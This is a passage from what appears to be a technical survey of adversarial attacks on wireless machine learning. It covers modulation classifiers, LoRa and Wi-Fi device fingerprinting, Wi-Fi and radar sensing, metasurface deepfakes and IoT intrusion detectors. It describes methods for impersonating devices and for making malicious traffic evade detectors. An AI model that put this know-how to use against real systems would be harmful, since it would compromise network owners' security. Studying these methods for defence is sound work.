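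The attack also weakened when the attacker did not know the network's architecture. A surrogate with the same architecture but different training data worked about as well as the other attacks with limited channel information. When the surrogate had one additional hidden layer, the attack did about as badly at high power as the attack that ignored the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation transferred easily between two very different networks, but they tested it without a channel between the attacker and the classifier. Their black-box result may therefore be weak evidence that such attacks work over the air.

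The channel also limits how many receivers one transmission can fool. A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on another because it reached the second through a different channel. To fool both, Kim and colleagues added the two receivers' gradients, each corrected for its own channel, and used the sum to choose the perturbation's direction. This worked better than designing two perturbations separately and blending them, but the attacker has to know both channels.

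The defence was randomized smoothing, which added noisy copies of each signal during training. With ten copies and very weak noise, the network was more accurate than the original at every perturbation strength tested, but stronger noise reduced accuracy. Part of the gain came from the extra training data, because the network had more parameters than the dataset had signals.

The defended receiver classifies 20 noisy copies of each incoming signal and takes a vote between the two most common labels. It outputs the winning label only if a statistical test rules out an even split with 95% confidence, which requires at least 15 votes out of 20. In one example, an attack had made a QAM64 signal look like QAM16. The correct label won only 14 to 6, so the receiver gave no answer. In another, the receiver labeled all 20 copies of an attacked QAM64 signal correctly, which undid the attack.

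### What hiding costs the transmitter

In Hameed and colleagues' work, a transmitter perturbs its own signal to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. The perturbation and the message leave from the same antenna and pass through the same channel, so they stay aligned. But the perturbation also reaches the intended receiver, where it can cause errors.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) added FGSM perturbations to simulated transmissions, then applied noise and receiver errors. They measured both how often the eavesdropper classified the signal correctly and how many bits the intended receiver got wrong. They simulated the whole link in software, without fading, although they describe the attacks as over the air.

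BPSK was the easiest modulation to hide. With a perturbation 8 dB below the signal, the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power (1.6 times as much) to match its error rate without the attack at an SNR of 10 dB. An eavesdropper with very good reception was wrong nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB still recognised the modulation 20% of the time. Reducing that to about zero took a stronger perturbation, 4 dB below the signal, and about 4 dB more power (2.5 times as much). QPSK also needed about 4 dB more power, and the eavesdropper's accuracy fell below 20%.

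QAM16 was much harder to protect because its sixteen points lie close together. A point needs to move only about 0.32 of the signal's average amplitude to reach the boundary with its neighbour. A perturbation 4 dB below the signal has about 0.63 of that amplitude, though the receiver's filter removes some of it. At this strength, the intended receiver got about 16% of the bits wrong even without noise. Flowers and colleagues conclude that such an attack would often hurt the receiver more than the eavesdropper.

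Small receiver errors also weakened the attacks. Against a perturbation 12 dB below the signal, the eavesdropper's accuracy rose by 20% when its window started four samples late. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised accuracy by about 10%. Noise often helped the eavesdropper too. For one BPSK signal, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough on average to restore the correct classification. Each of these perturbations was fitted to one exact input, unlike Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation, which tolerated shifts in time.

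Flowers and colleagues also tested the effect of input length by training three versions of the network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The longest window gave the highest accuracy without an attack but the lowest once the perturbation was less than 15 dB below the signal. This result fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples.

### Staying inside the signal's band

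DelVecchio and colleagues trained an attack to keep its energy inside the signal's frequency band, where an eavesdropper's filter can't easily remove it. The later *Dual-Domain Constraints* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) limits the perturbation in both frequency and time.

To limit the frequencies, they pass the gradient through a copy of the eavesdropper's filter H at each step of PGD:

$$S'_{t+1} = S'_t + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(H \cdot \nabla L(S'_t)\big).$$

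Here S′ is the altered signal and β is the step size. Components that the filter would remove barely affect the step. The sender can guess a suitable filter because they know the signal's bandwidth.

Wen and colleagues limit the perturbation to certain moments using Grad-CAM, which scores how much each moment of the signal influences the classifier, as Tamura and colleagues did for handwriting. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and remove the perturbation wherever the score is below 0.6. This leaves the rest of the signal unchanged, which should reduce the harm to the intended receiver, though they don't measure its bit errors.

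The test used simulated signals with 26 modulations and a perturbation 20 dB below the signal. The attacker knew the classifier. The fooling rate is the share of originally correct classifications that changed.

| Attack | Fooling rate without a filter | Fooling rate with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.0% | 45.3% |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.6% | 44.1% |
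| Time and frequency limits | 92.8% | 90.2% |

The new attack also kept a fooling rate of at least 87.9% with three other types of filter and with wider bandwidths. Filtering reduced the older perturbations' power relative to the signal by only about 25% to 31%, yet it halved their fooling rates. Much of their effect apparently came from frequencies that carry little of the message.

The comparison favours the new attack because only that attack used information about the filter. Ordinary PGD might do much better if its gradients were also computed through the filter. The table mainly shows the value of knowing the eavesdropper's preprocessing.

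The results also don't show how fading would affect the perturbation. The dataset's signals had passed through five kinds of simulated channel, three of them with fading, but Wen and colleagues added the perturbation afterwards. They leave testing it under fading for future work.

### Making one LoRa device pass for another

Fooling a fingerprinting system can be more valuable to an attacker than causing a wrong modulation label, because the system may control which devices are trusted. In a 2023 study, Ma and colleagues recorded 1,000 packets from each of ten LoRa devices in an office and trained three kinds of neural network to tell the devices apart. The convolutional network was 98.4% accurate.

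A targeted attack then used PGD to make packets from all ten devices look like they came from Device 7. With a perturbation 30 dB below the signal, the network assigned 36.1% of packets to Device 7. At 25 dB below, where the perturbation has about 6% of the signal's amplitude, it assigned 93.2%. These figures include packets that really came from Device 7, so the share would be about 10% without an attack.

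Ma and colleagues used real devices and packets, but they did not transmit the perturbation over the air. With full knowledge of the network, they added it to each packet's finished spectrogram, a map of the signal's strength over time and frequency.

Poor reception made these networks easier to fool. With a perturbation 40 dB below the signal, PGD misled one recurrent network on 42.2% of packets at an SNR of 50 dB and on 91.3% at 20 dB. Flowers and colleagues, who added noise after computing the perturbation, found that it often weakened the attack. The LoRa test added noise to the recordings and apparently computed the perturbations from the noisy versions, so an attacker who can't predict the noise may not get this advantage.

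Ma and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who knows much less. They computed a universal perturbation using a surrogate network and ten LoRa devices of their own, then applied it to packets from ten other devices. The target network had a different architecture than the surrogate, and they recorded the target packets months after those used to compute the perturbation.

The test also allowed for the time an attacker needs to react. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical pieces of signal. The attacker listens to the first two to find the packet's timing, then switches to transmitting, which adds a delay of up to 1 millisecond. At the test's settings, each piece lasts about 1 millisecond, so the perturbation can cover between five and six of the eight. An attacker who transmitted continuously, without aligning the perturbation to the packet, did worse.

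With all these restrictions combined, a perturbation 18 dB below the signal caused the convolutional network to misclassify 81.7% of packets, though the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%. Both figures are close to the attack's limit of 90% with ten devices. This limit exists because a strong universal perturbation pushes every packet towards the same device, and packets that come from that device still count as correct. The attack is weaker than impersonating Device 7 because the attacker doesn't choose which device the packets will resemble.

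This attacker knew the radio protocol and used the same kind of spectrogram as the target, although Ma and colleagues describe it as having almost no prior knowledge of the target. They again added the perturbation by computer, and simulated the synchronisation and delay. The result is good evidence that a perturbation can work across devices, networks and days, but it doesn't show whether one still works after being transmitted by radio.

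The tests also relabel packets from devices that the network already recognizes, whereas an intruder would want to get a new device accepted. Sagduyu and Erpek (2024) simulate such intruders in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*. They recorded two real LoRa devices, estimated the distribution of the IQ samples, and drew imitation signals from it, with small differences in power and phase. A convolutional network identified the device with 90.6% accuracy and separated real signals from imitations with 97.6% accuracy.

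They then attacked both classifiers with FGSM. A perturbation made for one could be much less effective on the other, but combining the classifiers' gradients gave a single perturbation that worked on both. Kim and colleagues had combined the gradients of two receivers in a similar way.

### A test with real radios

Restuccia, D’Oro and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, went further and tested fingerprinting attacks on a radio testbed. They also put several kinds of radio attack into one optimisation problem:

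$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{c} \omega_c\, f_c(z_s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(z_s) \le 0.$$

The attacker chooses φ, which can be a jamming signal or a filter for the attacker's own transmission. The receiver gets the waveform z, and its network assigns probability f to class c. For a targeted attack by an outsider, the weight ω is +1 for the target class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The limits g keep the signal's energy and bit errors low enough for the receiver to decode it.

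The weight of −1 matters because raising the target's probability may not be enough to change the network's answer. If an attack raises it from 0.1 to 0.4 and the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still picks the true class. Summing the results over S waveforms makes the attack work on many inputs instead of one.

In simulations, a jamming signal reduced the accuracy of a 24-class modulation classifier from 60% to about 20% without fading, and to about 30% with fading and a strong signal. The same study also used recordings of 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft transmitters, but the attacker's channel was again simulated.

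For their testbed, Restuccia and colleagues trained a network to recognise five radios of the same model sending identical Wi-Fi signals, so that it could tell them apart only by their hardware flaws. The attackers then used five other radios to impersonate them. When these sent ordinary signals, the network gave the intended label 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Replaying recordings of the real devices raised this to only 30%. Restuccia and colleagues attribute the poor result to the channel, though a replaying radio also adds its own hardware flaws to the signal.

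Their alternative, FIRNet, learns a filter that reshapes the attacker's signal before transmission:

$$y[n] = \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \phi_i\, x[n-i].$$

Each sample the filter outputs is a weighted sum of the M most recent input samples. The weights φ are complex numbers, so they can change the signal's amplitude and phase. For example, a single weight of 0.5j halves every sample's amplitude and turns its phase by 90 degrees. Training starts from a filter that leaves the signal almost unchanged and adjusts the weights until the receiver's network classifies the signal as coming from the intended device. Because the training signals pass through the channel and the receiver's processing, the attacker doesn't need a separate model of either.

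With a tight limit on the filter's weights, the classifier assigned every FIRNet signal to the same device. A looser limit raised the fooling rate to 79%, and a filter with 20 weights and a very loose limit reached 97%. Restuccia and colleagues report that the changes to the IQ samples stayed small.

However, the target network was weak. It recognised the five real devices only 59% of the time, less often than it gave the imitations their intended label. It had evidently learned features that a filter can exaggerate. A more accurate fingerprinting system might be harder to fool, and an attacker would have less room for error against one that covers hundreds of devices.

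FIRNet also needs feedback from the receiver. Its training uses the probabilities that the receiver's network outputs, which a real receiver would rarely reveal, although Restuccia and colleagues call the attack black-box. They suggest using the receiver's acknowledgements as a yes-or-no signal instead, but the 97% figure comes from training with the full probabilities.

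## How are Wi-Fi and radar sensing systems deceived?

A Wi-Fi device estimates CSI by assuming that the router sent the standard preamble, so any change to the preamble looks like a change in the room. For example, suppose the standard value on one frequency is 1 and the channel multiplies it by 0.8. If the router sends 1.5 instead, the device receives 1.2 and estimates the channel as 1.2 rather than 0.8. An activity recogniser that reads a series of these estimates may mistake the router's changes for the effects of a moving body.

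Attackers who control the router also avoid the alignment problem that weakens other attacks by radio, because their perturbation travels with the signal.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, used two programmable (software-defined) radios to test an attack that alters packet preambles. On one frequency, the amplitude of the channel state information (CSI) was 1.19 with the standard preamble and 3.59 when they tripled it. They then used the Carlini–Wagner method to find a universal perturbation, a single set of multipliers between 0.5 and 3 meant to work across samples. In tests in an apartment, an office and on a balcony, a model that recognises six activities gave the attacker's chosen label to 90.5% of the altered samples. Packet loss rose only from 14.2% to 16.2%, although the link was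 evidently poor already.

That attack used full knowledge of the recogniser. When Li and colleagues made the perturbation on one network and tested it on another, the success rate fell to 66.0% for a network trained on different people, 49.1% for a different convolutional network, 27.2% for an LSTM and 20.0% for a transformer. Guessing among six activities would give about 17%. An attack with full knowledge of a transformer succeeded 86.8% of the time, so transformers are not especially resistant.

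Li and colleagues imagine an attacker who installs malicious firmware on a router, perhaps disguised as an update to open-source firmware such as OpenWrt. But Kim and colleagues, who built the privacy system GRAW, report that neither ordinary Wi-Fi chips nor OpenWrt gives access to the preamble. Both teams used software-defined radios, so neither has shown that a compromised home router could do this.

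### What earlier attacks had to know

Several older attacks needed much more information about their target. WiCAM edits the CSI inside the receiving device, concentrating its changes on the most influential frequencies and moments. *IS WARS* (2021) attacks activity recognition through the radio signal, and notes that ZigBee and Bluetooth devices already interfere with sensing at 2.4 GHz. *WiAdv* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attacks gesture recognition with radios. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes note that these radios send and receive at the same time.

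Kim and colleagues compare GRAW with three of the earlier attacks as follows. "Timing" covers the length and duration of the target's window and its sampling rate.

| Attack | What it changes | Needs the target model? | Needs the target's timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCAM | CSI inside the device | Yes | Yes |
| *IS WARS* | Radio signal | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Preamble | No | Yes |
| GRAW | Preamble | No | No |

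They also criticise WiAdv for assuming knowledge of the target's architecture and perfect synchronisation. The "no" for Li and colleagues' target model needs qualifying, because their attack can run without knowing the model but barely beat guessing on an unknown transformer. When Li and colleagues say their attack needs no synchronisation, they mean with the packet, which carries the altered preamble. Kim and colleagues mean synchronisation with the recogniser's window, which spans many packets.

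### How GRAW works without seeing its target

GRAW runs in a router and is designed to stop a device on the network from recognising what people nearby are doing. Kim and colleagues expect residents to switch it on when they want privacy. In *Privacy Protection in WiFi Sensing via CSI Fuzzing* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues also alter part of the preamble to protect privacy.

Preparation starts with a surrogate. Kim and colleagues record CSI while people perform known activities, then train a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each recording both forwards and backwards, to recognise them. For each recording, they compute a reference perturbation:

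$$\hat{A} = \alpha\,\nabla_H L(f'(H),\, z).$$

Here H is the CSI for a complete activity, f′ is the surrogate, z is the correct label and α sets the strength. The method resembles FGSM but keeps the gradient's size as well as its sign.

GRAW can't compute this perturbation live, because the gradient depends on the whole activity, including movements that haven't happened yet. Kim and colleagues therefore train a second network, called the policy, to produce a similar perturbation from only the five most recent CSI samples, which cover a tenth of a second at 50 samples a second.

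The obvious way to train the policy is to make it copy each reference value, which researchers call behavioural cloning. A policy trained like this often does badly in rooms it has not seen. Kim and colleagues instead used generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the policy π competes with another network, the discriminator D:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(H^{\ell}, A)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(H^{\ell}, \hat{A})\big)\big] - \lambda S(\pi).$$

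The discriminator receives recent CSI, Hˡ, together with a perturbation. It learns to give high scores to the policy's perturbations A and low scores to the reference perturbations Â. The policy learns to make its perturbations indistinguishable from the reference ones. The last term, weighted by λ, rewards variety in the policy's output. Training requires no feedback from the target, and the trained policy doesn't require the start time of the target's window.

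The router still needs the CSI at the other device. It can estimate this from packets the device sends, because a radio channel is the same in both directions at any given moment. When a person moves at 1.5 metres per second, an estimate at 5 GHz stays valid for about 20 milliseconds, so the devices have to exchange packets often.

### One preamble for several antennas

The policy chooses a separate change for each of the receiver's antennas, but one transmitted preamble reaches them all. If the router changes the preamble x by b, the CSI h at every antenna changes by the same proportion, b/x. GRAW therefore picks the proportion that comes closest to the desired changes a:

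$$\frac{b}{x} = \frac{h \cdot a}{\|h\|^2}.$$

Suppose the channels h to two antennas are (1, 2) and the desired change a is (0.1, −0.1). Then h · a is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, ‖h‖² is 1 + 4 = 5, and the proportion is −0.1/5 = −0.02. Multiplying h by this proportion gives the actual change, (−0.02, −0.04), which has the wrong sign at the first antenna and is less than half the desired size at the second.

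This example is unusually unfavourable because the desired change is almost at right angles to the channel. To halve a recogniser's accuracy in tests, GRAW needed less than 1.9 dB more perturbation than a hypothetical system with a separate preamble for each antenna pair. To reduce its accuracy to chance, GRAW needed less than 0.1 dB more.

GRAW must also limit the strength of its perturbations, because the receiver uses the same CSI estimate to decode data. It can't know how strong later perturbations will be, so it scales each one using those so far:

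$$B_i = \gamma\,\bar{B}_i\,\frac{\|x_{1:i}\|}{\|\bar{B}_{1:i}\|}.$$

B̄ is the perturbation before scaling, and γ is the target ratio of perturbation to preamble. Suppose the preamble's amplitude is always 1, γ is 0.5, and the first two unscaled perturbations are 0.2 and 0.4. GRAW sends 0.5 and then about 0.63. If both perturbations were available in advance, the scaled values would be 0.32 and 0.63, so GRAW's first value is too high but its second matches. Over complete activities, the average mismatch was below 5%.

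### How well GRAW hides an activity

Kim and colleagues tested GRAW on data from five environments, using two public datasets and one they recorded. Their seven target models included LSTMs, convolutional networks, a transformer and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). GRAW was the only radio-signal attack that lowered the accuracy of all seven to chance. On one dataset, it halved accuracy with a perturbation 2 dB weaker than the next-best attack needed.

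GRAW also transferred between rooms. After training in a room where walls blocked the direct path between router and device, it cut accuracy by 75% at a PSR of −3 dB in a room with a clear path. Behavioural cloning needed a PSR of +3 dB, which is twice GRAW's amplitude, to do the same.

The team tested GRAW live with two software-defined radios, each with two antennas. At a PSR of −4 dB, 99.7% of packets arrived and the attack success rate was over 50%, which by Kim and colleagues' definition means that the recogniser lost more than half its accuracy. It could still do considerably better than guessing among the five activities, so some private information remained. Reducing its accuracy to the level of guessing required a PSR of −2 dB, but packet delivery had already fallen to 96.3% at −3 dB. The radios can tolerate stronger perturbations if they use their antennas to make one data stream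 more reliable instead of sending separate streams.

A PSR of −4 dB is a large change, about 63% of the preamble's amplitude. Kim and colleagues compared GRAW with five other designed attacks but not with random noise of the same strength, so the results don't show how much of the damage comes from GRAW's design and how much from the size of the change. This matters more for studying the model's weaknesses than for protecting privacy.

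The protection also varied by activity. At −3 dB, one model recognised almost no falls but still recognised many instances of running. In the team's own dataset, most altered recordings were classified as "turn". A household that relies on Wi-Fi to detect falls could lose that service while a spying device still recognised some other activities. Kim and colleagues leave protecting legitimate sensing to future work.

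The GRAW paper describes the attack as needing zero knowledge of its target, but it still needs labelled recordings of the activities it should hide. It also needs a software-defined radio, unless router makers build the function into their products. A recogniser can weaken GRAW by first filtering its CSI with PCA. With that filter in place, behavioural cloning did more damage than GRAW.

### Making a panel imitate a person

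An attacker can also alter the reflections of a router's signal without changing the signal itself. One way to do this is with a metasurface, a flat panel of small reflectors that software can switch electronically. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) used a 36 by 25 cm panel of 256 elements to make Wi-Fi sensors register events that never happened.

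Each element either reflects the wave unchanged or reverses it. The panel therefore adds to the channel

$$H_{\text{meta}} = \sum_{l} r_l H_l, \qquad r_l = +1 \text{ or } -1,$$

where H_l is the path by way of element l. For example, if three elements contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the signs (+, −, +) give a total of 0.2 and (−, −, +) give −0.4. By switching patterns quickly, the attacker can imitate the changing reflection from a moving body.

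To create a deepfake, Kortz and colleagues first record a real event, such as someone clapping. They train a neural network to predict the channel that each pattern of the panel's switches produces, then use the network's gradients to search for a pattern that matches each moment of the recording. They search this way because 256 two-way switches have 2²⁵⁶ combinations, too many to try. The panel then runs through the chosen patterns at the speed of the original event.

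In the laboratory, the attacker controlled the transmitter and could measure the channel directly. For one pair of antennas at one frequency, the error was about −37 dB, or 0.02% of the channel's energy. Repeated measurements of an unchanged channel differed by −41 dB. When one pattern had to match 16 antenna pairs across a 160 MHz band, the error for clapping rose to −26.7 dB, or 0.2%. The error is a larger share of the changes caused by a person, because the channel's energy also includes stronger, steady reflections from walls.

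The next attack was more practical and needed no control of any Wi-Fi device. To help the router aim its signal, many Wi-Fi devices send it unencrypted measurements of the channel. The attacker recorded this feedback while someone breathed 10 times a minute, then used the panel to reproduce the pattern. Three published methods for measuring breathing put the fake breathing at 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute, but the test covered only one rate.

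Kortz and colleagues then tested attackers who couldn't observe the victim's channel. One placed an eavesdropping antenna at the mirror image of the victim antenna's position. Another built a replica of the victim's set-up in a different room and prepared the deepfakes there. The target was a small convolutional network that recognised five activities with 92% accuracy. The table shows how often the network gave the label the attacker intended.

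| Input | Eavesdropping antenna | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's genuine recordings | 90.7% | 46.7% |
| Deepfakes | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Deepfakes in random time order | 19.3% | 20.7% |

Random guessing would score 20%. Shuffling a deepfake in time removed its effect, so the network was responding to the imitated movement and not just to the panel's activity. In the replica, most of the loss came before the panel was involved, because the network often failed to recognise even the attacker's genuine recordings. The 34% result varied widely between test splits, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so it is much weaker evidence than the 58%.

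The attacker needs physical access to the room, a panel that works at the sensor's frequencies and a recording of the event. The room must stay much the same between preparation and attack. The experiments added fake events to still rooms and did not hide people who were moving. Noisier sensors were easier to deceive under the strict standard that a fake event must match a repeated measurement, while sensors with more antennas or a wider frequency band were harder to deceive.

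### A false scene or an oversensitive classifier?

Kortz and colleagues distinguish physical deepfakes from adversarial examples. An adversarial example stays close to the measurement of what really happened and exploits a weakness in the classifier, so training a better classifier can help. A deepfake reproduces the measurement of a different event, so it would fool even a perfect classifier that had no other information.

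*A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) attributes this vulnerability to the assumption that reflections are natural. It recommends checking whether an object remains consistent over time and from different viewpoints, frequencies or types of sensor, because an attacker would then have to fake several measurements at once.

Real attacks don't always fit into either category. Many of the activity deepfakes contained enough error to be misclassified, often as clapping or walking. An older metasurface attack, RISiren, switched between two patterns to imitate only the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that movement causes. The switching fooled classifiers that use the Doppler shift but left abrupt jumps in the raw channel.

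*The Battle of Metasurfaces* (Staat, Paar and Kumar, 2025) reproduced RISiren and gave the defender a second panel. The defender could notice the abrupt jumps in the channel and adjust the panel to cancel them. This may not work against a physical deepfake, which changes the channel as smoothly as the recorded event did.

An eavesdropper with its own metasurface panel can also defeat privacy protection. IRShield hides people's movements from eavesdroppers by randomly switching a metasurface panel beside the router. When Staat and colleagues gave the eavesdropper a panel too, so that it could also shape the radio channel, its detection rate for human motion rose from 45% to 86% under some conditions. Protection was also weaker when the IRShield panel faced away from the eavesdropper.

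### Creating false echoes on millimetre-wave radar

Millimetre-wave radar senses objects through echoes of its own signal. Many such radars transmit a chirp, whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, give the difference between the two as

$$f_{\text{IF}} = \frac{2dS}{c},$$

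where d is the object's distance, S is how fast the chirp's frequency rises and c is the speed of light. If the frequency rises by 50 MHz per microsecond, an object 3 metres away produces a difference of 1 MHz. A false signal that produces a difference of 2 MHz looks like an object 6 metres away.

Some attacks on radar need no transmitter. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MetaWave, which uses tags that absorb, reflect or change the polarisation of radar waves. TileMask uses passive reflections to stop neural networks from detecting objects. Researchers have mostly used such tags against self-driving cars.

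Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, studied radar that builds detailed images, as in airport screening. Their attacker transmits a false echo at every position from which the radar scans an object. The weights w set the strength and phase of each echo, and the attacker chooses them to minimise

$$\|\text{image}(w) - \text{target image}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2.$$

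The second term limits the transmitted power. The target image can be blank, which hides an object, or it can show a different object. The attack changes the image itself, so it is much closer to fabricating a scene than to exploiting a classifier. It even works on classical imaging algorithms, which have no trained model.

Dorje and colleagues measured radar and attack signals but simulated the attacks, because their hardware couldn't synchronise the two signals accurately enough. They also assumed that the attacker knew the radar's timing, its scanning positions and the echoes it received. Across ten imaging algorithms, the altered images resembled the attacker's target much more than the true image, with average structural similarity (SSIM) scores of 0.80 and 0.22 respectively.

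To hide an object, an attacker needed an average of 0.23 times the radar's signal power against five classical algorithms and 4.6 times against five deep-learning algorithms. One deep-learning algorithm required 12.5 times, which raised that average considerably, but even the easiest one to attack required more power than any classical algorithm. When the attacker was limited to a tenth of the radar's power, the deep-learning algorithms' images stayed closer to the true scene than to the blank image the attacker wanted. However, the two groups are not fully comparable because three of the deep-learning algorithms worked only on simulated radar data.

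## How can network traffic be changed to evade IoT intrusion detectors?

Most intrusion detectors label flow features that software computes from packets, not the packets themselves. An attacker who wants malicious traffic to look harmless therefore can't edit the features directly and can only change them by sending different packets.

That software groups packets with the same two addresses, two port numbers and protocol into a flow, then computes one row for each flow. If a compromised camera sends 10 packets of 100 bytes each, the row contains a count of 10, a total of 1,000 bytes and an average of 100 bytes. Suppose the detector would accept this flow if the average were 90 bytes. An attack designed for images would change only the average, but 10 packets that total 1,000 bytes can't average 90.

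The attacker could reach that average with real packets by adding two of 40 bytes each, since 1,080 / 12 = 90. But this also raises the packet count to 12 and the total to 1,080 bytes, lowers the minimum packet size from 100 bytes to 40, and raises the standard deviation of packet size from 0 to about 22. The extra packets might also trigger replies, which would change the features of the return traffic. Any of these changes could make the flow look more suspicious.

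### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which holds rows of numbers, from the problem space, which holds the real objects those numbers represent. Their experiments concern Android malware, but the distinction applies equally to network traffic.

Let φ be the software that turns traffic z into features x. An attacker can't simply run φ backwards, because many packet sequences produce the same row and some rows match no packets at all. φ usually has no gradient either. The attacker therefore has to search among transformations T of the real traffic, and gets

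$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

Here δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η represents the **side-effect features**, the further changes needed to keep the traffic valid. In the camera example, δ lowers the average by 10 bytes, while η includes the two extra packets, the 80 extra bytes and the wider spread of sizes. Side effects don't follow the model's gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack. The attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

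Pierazzi and colleagues sort the constraints on T into four families. The examples here apply them to traffic.

| Constraint | Example for network traffic |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | An attacker can delay or pad their own packets but can't edit another device's replies. |
| Preserved semantics | A flood still has to overload its target. |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change has to survive any cleaning of the traffic before feature extraction. |
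| Plausibility | An analyst who inspects the traffic should find nothing odd. |

They also proved that a feature-space attack is necessary for a problem-space attack but not sufficient. If no permitted row of feature values fools the model, no real traffic can, but if some row does, the attacker still needs packets that produce it. Tests on rows alone can therefore rule out an attack in principle but can't show that one is possible with real traffic. A failed run of PGD isn't enough to rule one out, because PGD can miss rows that fool the model.

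Researchers still run attacks without these constraints. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) let their attack change each of the 114 features independently in N-BaIoT, a dataset of normal and botnet traffic from IoT devices. They describe the result as a vulnerability of the model and don't claim that every altered row could be real traffic.

### How many altered rows break the rules?

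In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (May 2025), Grini, Taheri and colleagues measured how often standard attacks produce impossible rows. They ran seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, on malicious traffic from the NSL-KDD dataset. A filter then rounded yes-or-no features to 0 or 1 and checked that each row had exactly one protocol and that its service and connection flag could occur with that protocol. For example, a row that combined TCP with a UDP service would fail.

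The worst attack produced invalid rows 80.3% of the time. Carlini–Wagner produced the fewest, probably because it keeps changes small. FGSM and PGD are poorly suited to the task because they alter every feature, including the protocol.

Grini and colleagues then compared the attacks before and after filtering. Their measure, "severity", is apparently the share of malicious examples that get past the detector. Filtering reduced it by 52% to almost 100% for most attacks. The table shows how examples made on a small fully connected network transferred to other models. JSMA is an attack that changes only a few influential features.

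| Target | PGD, before → after | JSMA, before → after | Carlini–Wagner, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.8% → 1.7% | 36.3% → 25.6% | 35.8% → 25.6% |
| Random forest | 48.0% → 4.3% | 41.6% → 4.3% | 39.2% → 31.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.4% → 0.9% | 35.4% → 44.1% | 35.3% → 25.8% |
| Convolutional network | 54.4% → 0.2% | 23.8% → 10.0% | 8.5% → 1.9% |

When the adversarial examples were kept valid, severity fell in 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and target tested, and rose only with JSMA on the nearest-neighbour model. The paper nevertheless concludes that keeping examples valid often increases their impact.

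I would not read these drops as a measure of how safe the detectors are.

The attacks didn't apply the rules while searching, so an attack that searched only among valid rows might succeed far more often. The published filter checks categories but not whether packet counts, bytes and durations are consistent with each other, so some of the rows that passed may still be impossible. Grini and colleagues frame the work around IoT, but NSL-KDD is a general benchmark derived from the 1999 KDD Cup data. They edited rows in the dataset rather than sending packets, and they didn't test whether the malicious traffic would still work.

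### Moving a flow towards normal traffic

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) builds the constraints into the attack. Its detectors use 13 features, and the attacker directly changes only the flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Changing these also changes the totals and rates. The replies, protocol and port numbers stay fixed.

Their method, Distance to Target Center (D2TC), moves a malicious flow x₀ towards M, the average of normal flows:

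$$x_t = \mathrm{Project}\big(x_0 + c\,t\,(M - x_0)\big).$$

Here c is a small fraction and t is the number of the attempt. If a malicious flow lasts 0.2 seconds, normal flows average 2.2 seconds and c is 0.1, the first attempt lasts 0.4 seconds and the second 0.6. The projection keeps values within their valid ranges and related features consistent. Another formula in the paper moves every chosen feature by the same amount. At each attempt, D2TC tries changing each of the three features alone and in every combination, and stops when a surrogate model labels the flow harmless. D2TC needs no gradients, so it works on decision trees and random forests, which are common in intrusion detection.

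Debicha and colleagues tested an evasion attack on Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT, two datasets recorded in laboratory networks. The detection rate of an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, fell from 100% to 14% for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) floods in Bot-IoT, and from 96% to 38% in ToN-IoT. All four types of detector caught over 90% of backdoor traffic before it was altered and under 10% afterwards. On average, the detectors still caught between 49% and 64% of the altered flows, depending on the type of detector.

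The attacker's surrogate model and the defender's detector were trained on separate halves of the same dataset. The two halves shared a network, a set of attack tools and a list of features, which makes it easier for adversarial examples to transfer than it would be for a real outsider's.

This experiment also changed flow records rather than live packets. Debicha and colleagues argue that the attacks still function because the changes are small, with duration changing by about a second or less on average. But if a flood sends 1,000 packets in half a second, stretching it by one second cuts its rate from 2,000 packets a second to about 670. The detector may then miss the flood partly because it is weaker. Keeping the replies fixed is also an assumption, since sending more packets could draw more replies.

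### Generating flows that resemble real ones

D2TC relies on someone knowing which features an attacker can change. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, try to choose the features automatically. They compute the correlation r between every pair of features, convert it into a distance,

$$d = \sqrt{2(1-r)},$$

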